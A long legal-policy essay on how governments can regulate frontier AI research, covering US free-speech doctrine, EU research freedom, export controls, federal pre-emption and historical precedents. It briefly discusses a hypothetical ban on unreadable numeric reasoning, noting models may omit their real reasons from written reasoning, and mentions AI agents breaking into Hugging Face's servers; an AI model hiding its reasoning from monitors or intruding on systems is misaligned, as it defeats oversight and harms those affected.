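In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a language model produces text. The model has no such rights. Its developer built it to produce almost any text and did not intend to say the particular words it produces. The user asked for the words but did not say them. He accepts that limits on outputs may sometimes burden users' right to receive information, so judges would still review some laws, but he thinks such review should be the exception.

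Opponents rely on the same right to receive information. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, cites a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring Americans to confirm in writing that they wanted to receive communist propaganda by post. Barthold concludes that a text's origin does not matter if someone in America wants to read it. He adds that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and limit a model's answers, and he would apply strict scrutiny to most restrictions on outputs. Mark and Scher take a position in between. They expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model as a tool, without treating the model itself as a speaker.

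Salib is right that no one has clearly spoken when a chatbot answers a question. But he concedes that listeners have a right to receive information, and that concession is hard to limit because most people use chatbots to get information. A law against answering questions about a historical massacre would severely burden that right even if the answer had no author. His view is more convincing for AI agents, because an agent that logs into a company's server is not telling anyone anything. Instructions for making a pathogen fall between these cases because they are text, but the government has an unusually strong reason to suppress them.

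One court has doubted that AI outputs are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot, and said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The parties later settled, so the remark has little authority. Another test may come from Minnesota, where xAI has challenged a ban on AI "nudify" tools. The Justice Department backed the company in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

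### Licensing a release or classifying research

Mark and Scher compare two schemes that Congress might adopt. Under approval regulation, a developer would need a licence to train a frontier model, publish its weights or sell access to it. Under research classification, officials could declare certain AI findings secret and punish anyone who published them. They think approval regulation would be considerably easier to defend in court.

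Classifying AI research would restrict papers, which have the strongest constitutional protection. In the Pentagon Papers case, the secret label did not itself stop the newspapers from publishing, so the government had to ask a court for an order. A government that classified AI research would have to do the same. For nuclear weapons, the government could point to their known destructive power. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had produced no comparable demonstration of destructive power. The break-in at Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can cause real harm, but an intrusion into one company's servers is far less serious than a nuclear explosion, and nobody has traced the break-in to a published paper.

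A licensing scheme could target what a model does, such as helping to make a weapon, rather than the opinions it expresses. A court might then treat the scheme as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. Judges have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing a catastrophe should also qualify.

The government could lose that argument, because testers judge a language model largely by reading its text. Mark and Scher think a licence could survive even strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. If the risk of future harm justified that ban, the risk that a released model would help terrorists make biological weapons might justify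 a licence. Loss of control over a model is more speculative, and Mark and Scher expect some judges to find it too abstract.

A licensing law can also include the safeguards that courts require: clear criteria, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. The licensing scheme in *Bernstein* failed because it lacked safeguards like these. They would be hard to provide for frontier models because experts don't agree on what makes a model safe enough, and thorough testing takes time. A licence that required specified tests and secure storage of the weights would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than one that let officials decide whether a model was "acceptable".

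### Compelled disclosure

American state laws on frontier AI mostly avoid the problem of restraint by relying on disclosure, but making a company publish something also regulates its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court may apply. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The intermediate *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, which broadly means speech connected with a sale. The lenient *Zauderer* test applies to some commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and most laws that qualify for it survive.

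California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is the leading test case. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted works. xAI sued, claiming among other things that the law unlawfully compels speech. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

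The ruling was less favourable to California than the result suggests. Bernal applied *Central Hudson* instead of the lenient test, and, as Sokhansanj and Arnold report, warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI also argues that publication would destroy its trade secrets and so take its property without compensation. Bernal found this claim too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without suing, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, which does not help xAI's case. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and its judges seemed sceptical of the company, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

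A climate case may be more relevant to SB 53. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one on California's climate disclosure laws, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts relevant to their business. But it held that requiring companies to publish reports on climate-related financial risk probably violates the First Amendment, because they would have to make predictive and subjective judgments.

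SB 53 contains duties of both kinds. Reporting which tests a developer ran is like reporting its own emissions, but estimating how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to the climate risk reports. California could answer that a safety framework describes the developer's own product and plans, and that preventing mass deaths is a more compelling aim than informing investors. Sending the assessments confidentially to officials might not solve the problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online services assess risks to children, even though those reports would have gone to the state, not the public.

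The AB 2013 appeal could also affect other AI transparency laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling limited to training data would do them much less damage.

### Research freedom in Germany and the EU

Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, declares that art and science, research and teaching are free. The Federal Constitutional Court defines scientific activity broadly, as any serious and planned attempt to find the truth. The right covers the choice of research question and method as well as the publication of results, so it protects the direction of research much more directly than the First Amendment does.

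Unlike many other rights in Germany's Basic Law, freedom of research under Article 5(3) has no clause authorising the legislature to limit it by ordinary statute. A limit is lawful only if it protects something else of constitutional rank, such as life and health, and the legislature must balance the two. Administrative convenience and economic policy are not sufficient grounds, but the rule still leaves room for precaution. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld the main restrictions in Germany's Genetic Engineering Act, including a public register of sites where genetically modified organisms are grown and strict liability for contamination, and accepted that the legislature could act before scientists had settled how dangerous the technology was.

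Most German legal scholars think industrial researchers can invoke the right too, as long as they are genuinely trying to find something out. A laboratory studying why models deceive their users would have a good claim. A team adjusting a chatbot to sell more subscriptions would probably have to rely on the freedom to pursue an occupation, which the legislature can restrict more easily. Article 19(3) extends basic rights to domestic companies where the nature of the right allows it, and the Constitutional Court has included companies from other EU countries. An American parent company cannot normally claim the right, but its German subsidiary and the researchers who work there can.

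German constitutional law matters less when a rule comes from the EU. Where EU law fully harmonises a subject, German judges apply the EU Charter instead, and only the EU's Court of Justice can declare an EU law invalid. Article 13 of the Charter provides that scientific research shall be free of constraint, but Article 52(1) allows the EU to limit this freedom by law if the limit respects the essence of the right and is proportionate to an aim of general interest or the rights of others. The aim need not have constitutional rank, so the Charter leaves legislators somewhat more freedom than Article 5(3) of the German Basic Law does.

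The wording of Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights does not restrict it to universities. In 2020 the Court of Justice applied it against Hungary's restrictions on foreign universities, and treated academic freedom as protecting institutions as well as individual scholars. The court has not directly decided whether a company's laboratory can rely on the article. It probably can for real research. A company can also rely on its freedom to conduct a business under Article 16, though legislators may limit that freedom more readily.

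### A ban on a training method

Suppose the EU prohibited every laboratory from training language models of any size to reason in sequences of numbers instead of readable text. Many models write out their intermediate steps in words, which developers read for signs of deception. Developers could not check a model this way if it passed only numbers from one step to the next.

A court would first ask whether an EU ban on "opaque reasoning" in AI models limits research freedom. It does, because choosing a training method is part of research. The ban would also have to be clear enough for researchers to obey. All neural networks compute in numbers, so a ban on "opaque reasoning" could cover every model. The EU would therefore have to define exactly which steps must be in words. The ban would probably leave the essence of the right intact, since scientists could still study AI in many other ways.

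Protecting people from models that nobody can monitor is clearly a legitimate aim, which under German law the government would tie to life and health. The ban must also be suitable, meaning that it contributes to this aim. If models often leave their real reasons out of the text they write, keeping that text readable protects people less. The court would probably still accept the ban as suitable, because legislators have considerable discretion when the science is uncertain.

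The ban would probably fail the necessity test, which requires the EU to choose the least restrictive measure that works equally well. The EU could allow the method in small models, and on isolated computers where safety researchers are learning to interpret the numbers. These exceptions would add little danger, and without them the ban would stop the research most likely to solve the problem.

A revised law might apply only above a compute threshold, allow permits for contained studies and expire after three years unless renewed. The court would last weigh the law's benefits against its burdens. Developers might have to accept slower or less capable models, and some discoveries would come later, but people could continue to monitor the most powerful models. The revised ban would probably survive. However, if small models proved able to do the same damage, exempting them would be harder to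 defend and the original ban would be easier to defend.

An American court might reach a similar result with less analysis. If it considered training to be conduct, it would not need to test the ban against the First Amendment. If it considered training expressive, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, unless it accepted Paradis's view that weights are pure speech.

### Which restrictions can stand

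The table sorts typical rules by how much justification they need. Where the Supreme Court or the Court of Justice has not ruled, the entries are predictions.

| Rule | United States | Germany and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing findings because of their conclusions | Barred | Barred in practice |
| Secrecy order for a dangerous technical paper | Barred unless the harm is direct, immediate and irreparable | Allowed only with very strong justification |
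| Licence to release a model | Probably allowed with clear criteria and judicial review | Allowed if proportionate |
| Ban on a training method | Probably allowed, with little or no justification if training is conduct | Allowed if proportionate |
| Duty to publish facts about a model | Probably allowed with justification | Allowed if proportionate |
| Duty to publish predictions of risk | Doubtful, at least in the western states | Allowed if proportionate |
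| Duty to secure weights or isolate dangerous tests | No speech question in most cases | Usually easy to justify |

General laws raise the fewest constitutional problems. An AI laboratory must comply with building codes and electricity permits like any other business, and neither American nor European courts would treat this as a violation of its freedom of research. A government may also decline to fund a project, since freedom of research does not normally include a right to a particular grant. But American courts sometimes strike down funding conditions that control what a researcher says outside the funded project.

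## How far does a rule reach beyond the government that made it?

Most frontier developers train their models in the United States or China. Other countries can still pass laws that apply to these developers. International law treats making a law and enforcing it as separate powers.

### Prescribing and enforcing

Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to apply its law to a person or an event. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel obedience, for instance by searching a building or arresting someone. A state may often prescribe rules for conduct abroad, but it may enforce them only on its own territory unless another state consents.

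The classic case began in 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. After the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1927 that Turkey could apply its criminal law to what the officer had done at sea. It also said that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission, so Turkey could arrest the officer only because he had come to Turkey.

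Today a state usually has to show some connection to the conduct it regulates. It may regulate events on its territory and the conduct of its own citizens and companies anywhere. It may also act against certain foreign threats to its security, such as the counterfeiting of its currency. Regulating conduct abroad because it has substantial effects at home is more disputed, though the EU's Court of Justice accepted this basis for competition law in a 2017 case about the chipmaker Intel. If an AI agent running at a laboratory in California broke into a server in Frankfurt, Germany could apply its computer-crime law, but German police could not search the laboratory and would have to ask the American authorities for help.

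### One model, in California and in Germany

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model in California and lets only its engineers there use it. It sells nothing in Europe and sends no output there. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can't require anything of this company, not even that it disclose the model's existence. The EU could pass a wider law based on the danger to people in Europe, but its officials would have no right to enter the laboratory, and American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' fines.

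Now suppose the company starts selling the same model to customers in Germany, and the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The Act then requires the company to assess risks, report incidents, secure the weights, publish a summary of the training data and appoint a representative in the EU who keeps the technical documentation ready for the AI Office. The Commission, which supervises these models instead of the German authorities, can ask how the company trained the model in California, even though the training took place long before the sale. The legal scholar Joanne Scott uses the term "territorial extension" for this technique, in which an event inside the EU triggers a duty that concerns conduct outside it.

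If a California company refuses to cooperate, the European Commission can fine it, collect the fine from whatever the company owns in the EU, and order it to withdraw its model from the EU market. But the Commission can't delete the weights in California or stop the engineers there from using them. A company without European assets risks only its European sales, so the EU's power over it depends on how much those sales are worth.

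### The Brussels effect

Companies often follow EU rules worldwide, even where no law requires it, because one version of a product is cheaper to make than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. She lists five conditions for it. The regulator must have a large market, enough expertise and sanctions to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must target something that cannot easily move, such as consumers rather than capital. Producers must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for the EU, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

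The EU's 450 million people are a large market for finished AI products, and that market cannot move. The United Kingdom lacks the EU's "market-shaping power" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025), so a foreign developer would have less reason to change its methods for a similar British law. The EU's rules are strict enough to matter, but the AI Office has only just begun to enforce them.

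Some stages of development are non-divisible, meaning that it is impractical to do them separately for each market, but others are not. The main pre-training run is so expensive that a developer does it once and is unlikely to repeat it just for Europe. If EU law affects the data used in that run, customers in Brazil also get a model trained on that data. A developer can also use a single risk assessment for every country.

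Developers can vary what they release by jurisdiction much more easily than how they train. In 2024 Meta, citing regulatory uncertainty, withheld from the EU the Llama models that can interpret images and released them elsewhere. It did not have to train anything differently. A developer can also sell Europeans an older model and keep its best one for its own researchers.

Internal research has no European customers. A company can test a new learning method on small models in California, or let an agent design its experiments there, regardless of what it sells in Germany. Some European requirements could still spread into the laboratory if managers prefer one testing procedure for the whole company. But the company could drop that procedure for models it never sells without losing any European sales. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to influence how companies train commercial models,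 but unlikely to have much influence on research direction or internal deployment.

### Following the chips

The United States can influence foreign AI development without relying on the sale of the finished model. Frontier training requires advanced chips, which American companies mostly design, and American export controls still apply to these chips abroad. The controls also cover some goods made entirely in other countries using American technology or equipment. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added two such rules. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the rules' aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

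Other governments have long disputed that American law can follow a product in this way. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested, and President Reagan lifted the restrictions within months.

The newest rule covers the use of chips as well as their sale. Chinese companies had been renting computing power on restricted chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre has needed an American licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at the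 equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Running for three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) gives a figure roughly ten times as large for GPT-4. A Chinese laboratory can still rent enough computing power for many experiments without a licence, but would need one for a frontier training run.

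The rule binds foreign data centres that have never exported anything. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if an operator switches installed chips to a restricted use, the agency treats the change as a transfer of those chips. If an operator will not give enough information about its customers, the agency presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. American officials can therefore put pressure on a data centre in Malaysia through its suppliers, without sending an inspector. WilmerHale questions whether the agency has the statutory power for all of this. The agency had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and it had supported a bill to extend them, but Congress has not passed it.

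Congress may soon tighten the controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that its leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The bills would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, require a tracking mechanism for exported chips, and restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies about the equipment, then impose controls on foreign manufacturers such as the Dutch company ASML.

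The controls have clearly reduced China's lawful supply of the best chips. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. But American refusals don't explain the whole shortage. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped by then. Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the best chip it is allowed to sell in China.

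Some restricted chips have reached Chinese users. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

It is harder to tell whether the controls have slowed Chinese models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That comparison ended in early 2025, before the latest rules, and nobody knows how good the Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. The chip shortage also gave DeepSeek a reason to look for training methods that need less computation, and the company published several. The controls may therefore have influenced the direction of Chinese research, though hardly in the way the United States intended. They do not require Chinese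 laboratories to test their models for danger or secure the models' weights.

### American states and the federal government

American states face a similar problem within their own country. California's laws apply to companies that sell nationwide, but a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

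President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and denied part of a federal broadband fund to states whose AI laws were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order did not cancel any state law. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do that.

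The Justice Department announced the task force in January 2026. In October it merged the group into a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters and also handles fraud and foreign misuse of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before a court ruled on the department's challenge to the act. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

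Legislation would be much more effective, and the main bill, the FRONTIER Act, is changing. Two House members introduced it in July 2026, and it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. California's SB 53 already requires risk transparency and incident reporting, but not outside audits. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes, and she had not released the full text. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

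State officials want to keep their powers. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for federal safety testing that would not pre-empt state law, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association proposed in November that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate. Under that division, the states would probably lose most of their role in frontier development.

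Even if Congress does nothing, the Constitution limits the states. It gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden interstate trade clearly more than the local benefit justifies. Trump's order names this as one ground for suing states. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The Court held that a state law isn't invalid merely because it changes how people work elsewhere.

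SB 53 looks fairly safe under *Ross* because it treats Californian and other developers alike, and publishing a safety framework costs little compared with the disasters the law is meant to prevent. California would have a weaker case for applying the law to a Texan laboratory that neither trained nor sold anything in California, because *Ross* left open challenges to laws that directly regulate conduct wholly outside the state.

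### Would strict rules move the research?

Leaving a market is different from moving a laboratory, although companies often warn that strict rules will drive AI development away. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said in December that some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too hard. A company could stop serving Utah, for example, without moving any of its researchers. A developer that moved its laboratory from Paris to Texas would still have to meet the EU's requirements for every model it sold in France. Relocation helps a company avoid rules that depend on where the work happens, such as a national ban on a training method, and it also helps with models the company never sells.

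Data centres are hard to move. Belfield estimated that the largest training run of 2030 could use five gigawatts, as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. But a company can build its next data centre in another country, and its staff can use it remotely, as Chinese companies did with chips they rented abroad. Electricity supply also influences which country a company chooses. Abiri quotes a 2025 submission in which Anthropic warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas if the United States did not meet their energy needs.

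Small teams can relocate quickly. In 2025 Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and several dozen engineers from China to Singapore. It had built its product on other companies' models, so it did not have to replace a large training cluster. Press reports connected the move with American investment restrictions, not safety law. Established laboratories tend to stay where their researchers live. DeepMind, for example, is still based in London even though Google bought it in 2014.

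Abiri argues that good regulation attracts investment because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research on how regulation affects competitiveness concerns environmental rules, and he cites a review that found their effects to be generally small. That finding makes it unlikely that a duty to publish a safety framework would drive a laboratory abroad. It is weak evidence about whether a ban on a valuable capability would do so, because a company could gain far more by moving to avoid the ban.

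Fear of foreign competition can weaken a rule even if no laboratory moves abroad. China dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI, though it kept security assessments and content controls. Abiri sees the change as part of the race with the United States, but acknowledges that outsiders can only infer Beijing's reasons.

A treaty could make relocation less useful by imposing similar duties in every participating country. It could also give foreign inspectors the permission they otherwise lack. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, does little of this for frontier research because it largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use.

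Belfield proposes a stronger agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. A company that moved to an uncertified country to escape regulation could not import the chips it needed. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies worldwide. He admits that the plan would be much less appealing if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made large clusters of chips less necessary. It would also have less influence over China if Chinese companies learned to make comparable chips. The United States would need a federal law on frontier AI for the agency to certify, and it currently has none.

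## Can a government close off or force a line of research?

A government with clear authority over a laboratory may still fail to change what its researchers work on. Governments have tried four main instruments: banning a kind of experiment, keeping findings secret, withdrawing public money, and setting a performance standard that no existing technology can meet. Past cases show the conditions under which each instrument can work, and help in judging whether those conditions hold for frontier AI.

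### The fourteen-day rule

In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Research must stop after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears (a visible line of cells that marks the future body's axis), whichever comes first. Anyone who breaks the limit risks up to ten years in prison, and a regulator licenses and inspects the laboratories.

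For about 25 years the 14-day rule barely constrained scientists, because embryos died in culture after roughly a week. It was first seriously tested in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then ended the experiments. No US federal law set such a limit, so the New York team was following a professional norm. Criminal law was therefore only part of the reason the rule held.

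Britain's 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research is relatively easy to enforce. Inspectors can check how many days an embryo has been grown, researchers get most embryos from fertility clinics, which keep records, and few laboratories have the skill to grow them for long. The limit also left scientists free to do the work they most wanted to do at the time. Now that they can reach it, many want it extended, and in November 2024 the British regulator proposed 28 days. Biologists have also learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells. These can skip the early stages, so their age in days is a poor measure of their development, and the definition of an embryo in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act probably doesn't cover them.

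### Bombs and ciphers

Scientists began nuclear secrecy before any statute required it. Mark and Scher recount that physicists led by Leo Szilard held back papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. One of the papers reported that graphite works well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of.

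The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this restraint into law. As amended in 1954, it restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy. The restriction applies even if no official has classified the data, and it covers private and university research. The 1954 amendments also gave industry access to more of this information, because the government wanted companies to build power stations.

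Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no terrorist group is publicly known to have one. It is hard to say how much secrecy helped limit the spread. The Soviet Union obtained the American design through spies and tested a close copy in 1949. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in under three years, but had no plutonium to build it. Secrecy probably slowed some programmes, but the shortage of nuclear material, which governments can guard far more easily than ideas, did more to limit the spread.

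By 1973, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate privately without first exchanging a secret key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret, but American academics found the idea independently and published it in 1976. By the 1990s the US government could no longer keep the mathematics secret, so it relied on the export licences that Bernstein and Junger challenged in court.

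American companies could export mass-market encryption fairly freely only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 ordinary workstations. Strong encryption had meanwhile spread abroad. The rules exempted printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code on paper, took the books to Europe and scanned them back into computers.

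The US government largely gave up its export controls on encryption in 2000. The controls had not stopped anyone from learning or writing strong encryption. For several years, though, they weakened the products of large American companies such as Netscape, which had sales to lose and so shipped an inferior version abroad. Some of that weakness outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into falling back on the old export-grade keys.

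### Withdrawing money

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, but scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could support research only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money. The decision allowed the first federal grants for this work, but researchers had expected more generous terms, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the permitted lines.

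Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect of the 2001 policy. They took 16 papers that a government report of June 2001 had identified as central to the field, and counted how many later papers by American and by foreign authors cited them each year. Counting American papers alone would not have been enough, because other countries were expanding their research anyway. They made the same counts for 51 central papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field had taken off in 1998, the same year as human stem cells, but the policy did not affect it.

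This comparison is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that papers on RNA interference double both in America and abroad, while stem-cell papers double abroad but stay level in America. If American stem-cell papers had kept pace with foreign ones, as American RNA interference papers did, they would have doubled too, so the estimated shortfall is 50 per cent.

Furman and colleagues found that American output fell short of the level their comparison predicted by 51 per cent in 2001, 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer statistically distinguish it from the predicted level. The 25 leading American universities lost about a third of their expected output on average and recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for example, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006 and kept the work physically separate from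 its federally funded laboratories. Other American institutions lost 46 per cent of their expected output and recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

The August decision itself had little effect on the 2001 figure, because papers in this field take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues link the figure to uncertainty after the 2000 election. Their method also misses scientists who changed direction and stopped citing the 16 papers. But the recovery is hard to dismiss, because it happened while the restriction was still in force.

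The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the policy increased stem-cell research worldwide by drawing in state governments, industry and philanthropists. Furman and colleagues' evidence partly supports this. Donors replaced federal money at rich universities, but no state paid out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. Furman and colleagues compared American with foreign output, which cannot show whether the world total rose.

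The American pause on gain-of-function research also worked through grants. In this research, virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them more dangerous. In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten of them. They lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

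A May 2025 executive order again suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and required officials to write stricter rules. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, a penalty the 2014 pause lacked. The order also called for a plan for privately funded work, which neither pause could stop.

Both pauses required someone to predict whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous, which virologists can often learn only by doing the experiment. The exemptions suggest that the 2014 definition covered work its drafters wanted to continue. Still, the threat to withhold funding is serious for most American virologists because they depend on federal grants. Frontier AI developers pay for their own research, so a government has very little funding to withhold from them.

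### Demanding technology that doesn't exist

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by 90 per cent for the 1975 model year. *Milestones*, a timeline of vehicle pollution control, gives the limits as 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. Nitrogen oxides had to fall to 0.4 grams per mile for the 1976 model year. *Time* reported in 1973 that Detroit's engineers could not reach these levels when Congress set them.

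Lawyers and economists call this a technology-forcing standard. Such a standard sets a limit and a test procedure, and leaves the design to the company (Johnson 2016, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*). The auto industry had told Congress's experts little that was encouraging. In 1969 Chrysler's head of emission control, Charles Heinen, told fellow engineers that carmakers had done the job of controlling emissions, and estimated that going further would cost $10 billion.

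The Act let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the deadline by one year. Five companies asked for the extra year, according to EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), and the agency at first refused. The companies challenged the refusal, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973) the appeals court sent the matter back to the agency because it had not adequately supported its prediction that the technology would be ready. The court also thought that wrongly holding the companies to the date would do more harm than wrongly giving them another year.

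In April 1973 the agency granted the one-year extension and set weaker interim limits. After more delays, Congress in 1977 moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, five and six years late. It also relaxed the 1981 limit for nitrogen oxides to one gram per mile, more than twice the original figure.

Even the interim limits changed what carmakers built. General Motors said in 1973 that fitting catalysts to its 1975 models was out of the question, but by 1975 it had them in 85 per cent of its cars, according to a text in the Congressional Record. A catalytic converter passes exhaust over metals that help turn it into less harmful gases faster. Lead in petrol ruins the metals, so the EPA also had to require unleaded petrol for these cars, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts. By 1981 carmakers favoured a converter that dealt with all three pollutants.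 By 2004 the limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams, less than a fifth of the target that Congress had abandoned. Cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

Johnson writes that few of the technologies existed before the legislation. That is true of the finished devices, but the engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, and chemists understood the reactions. Congress forced companies to turn a known principle into a cheap, durable and standard device, rather than to discover a new principle.

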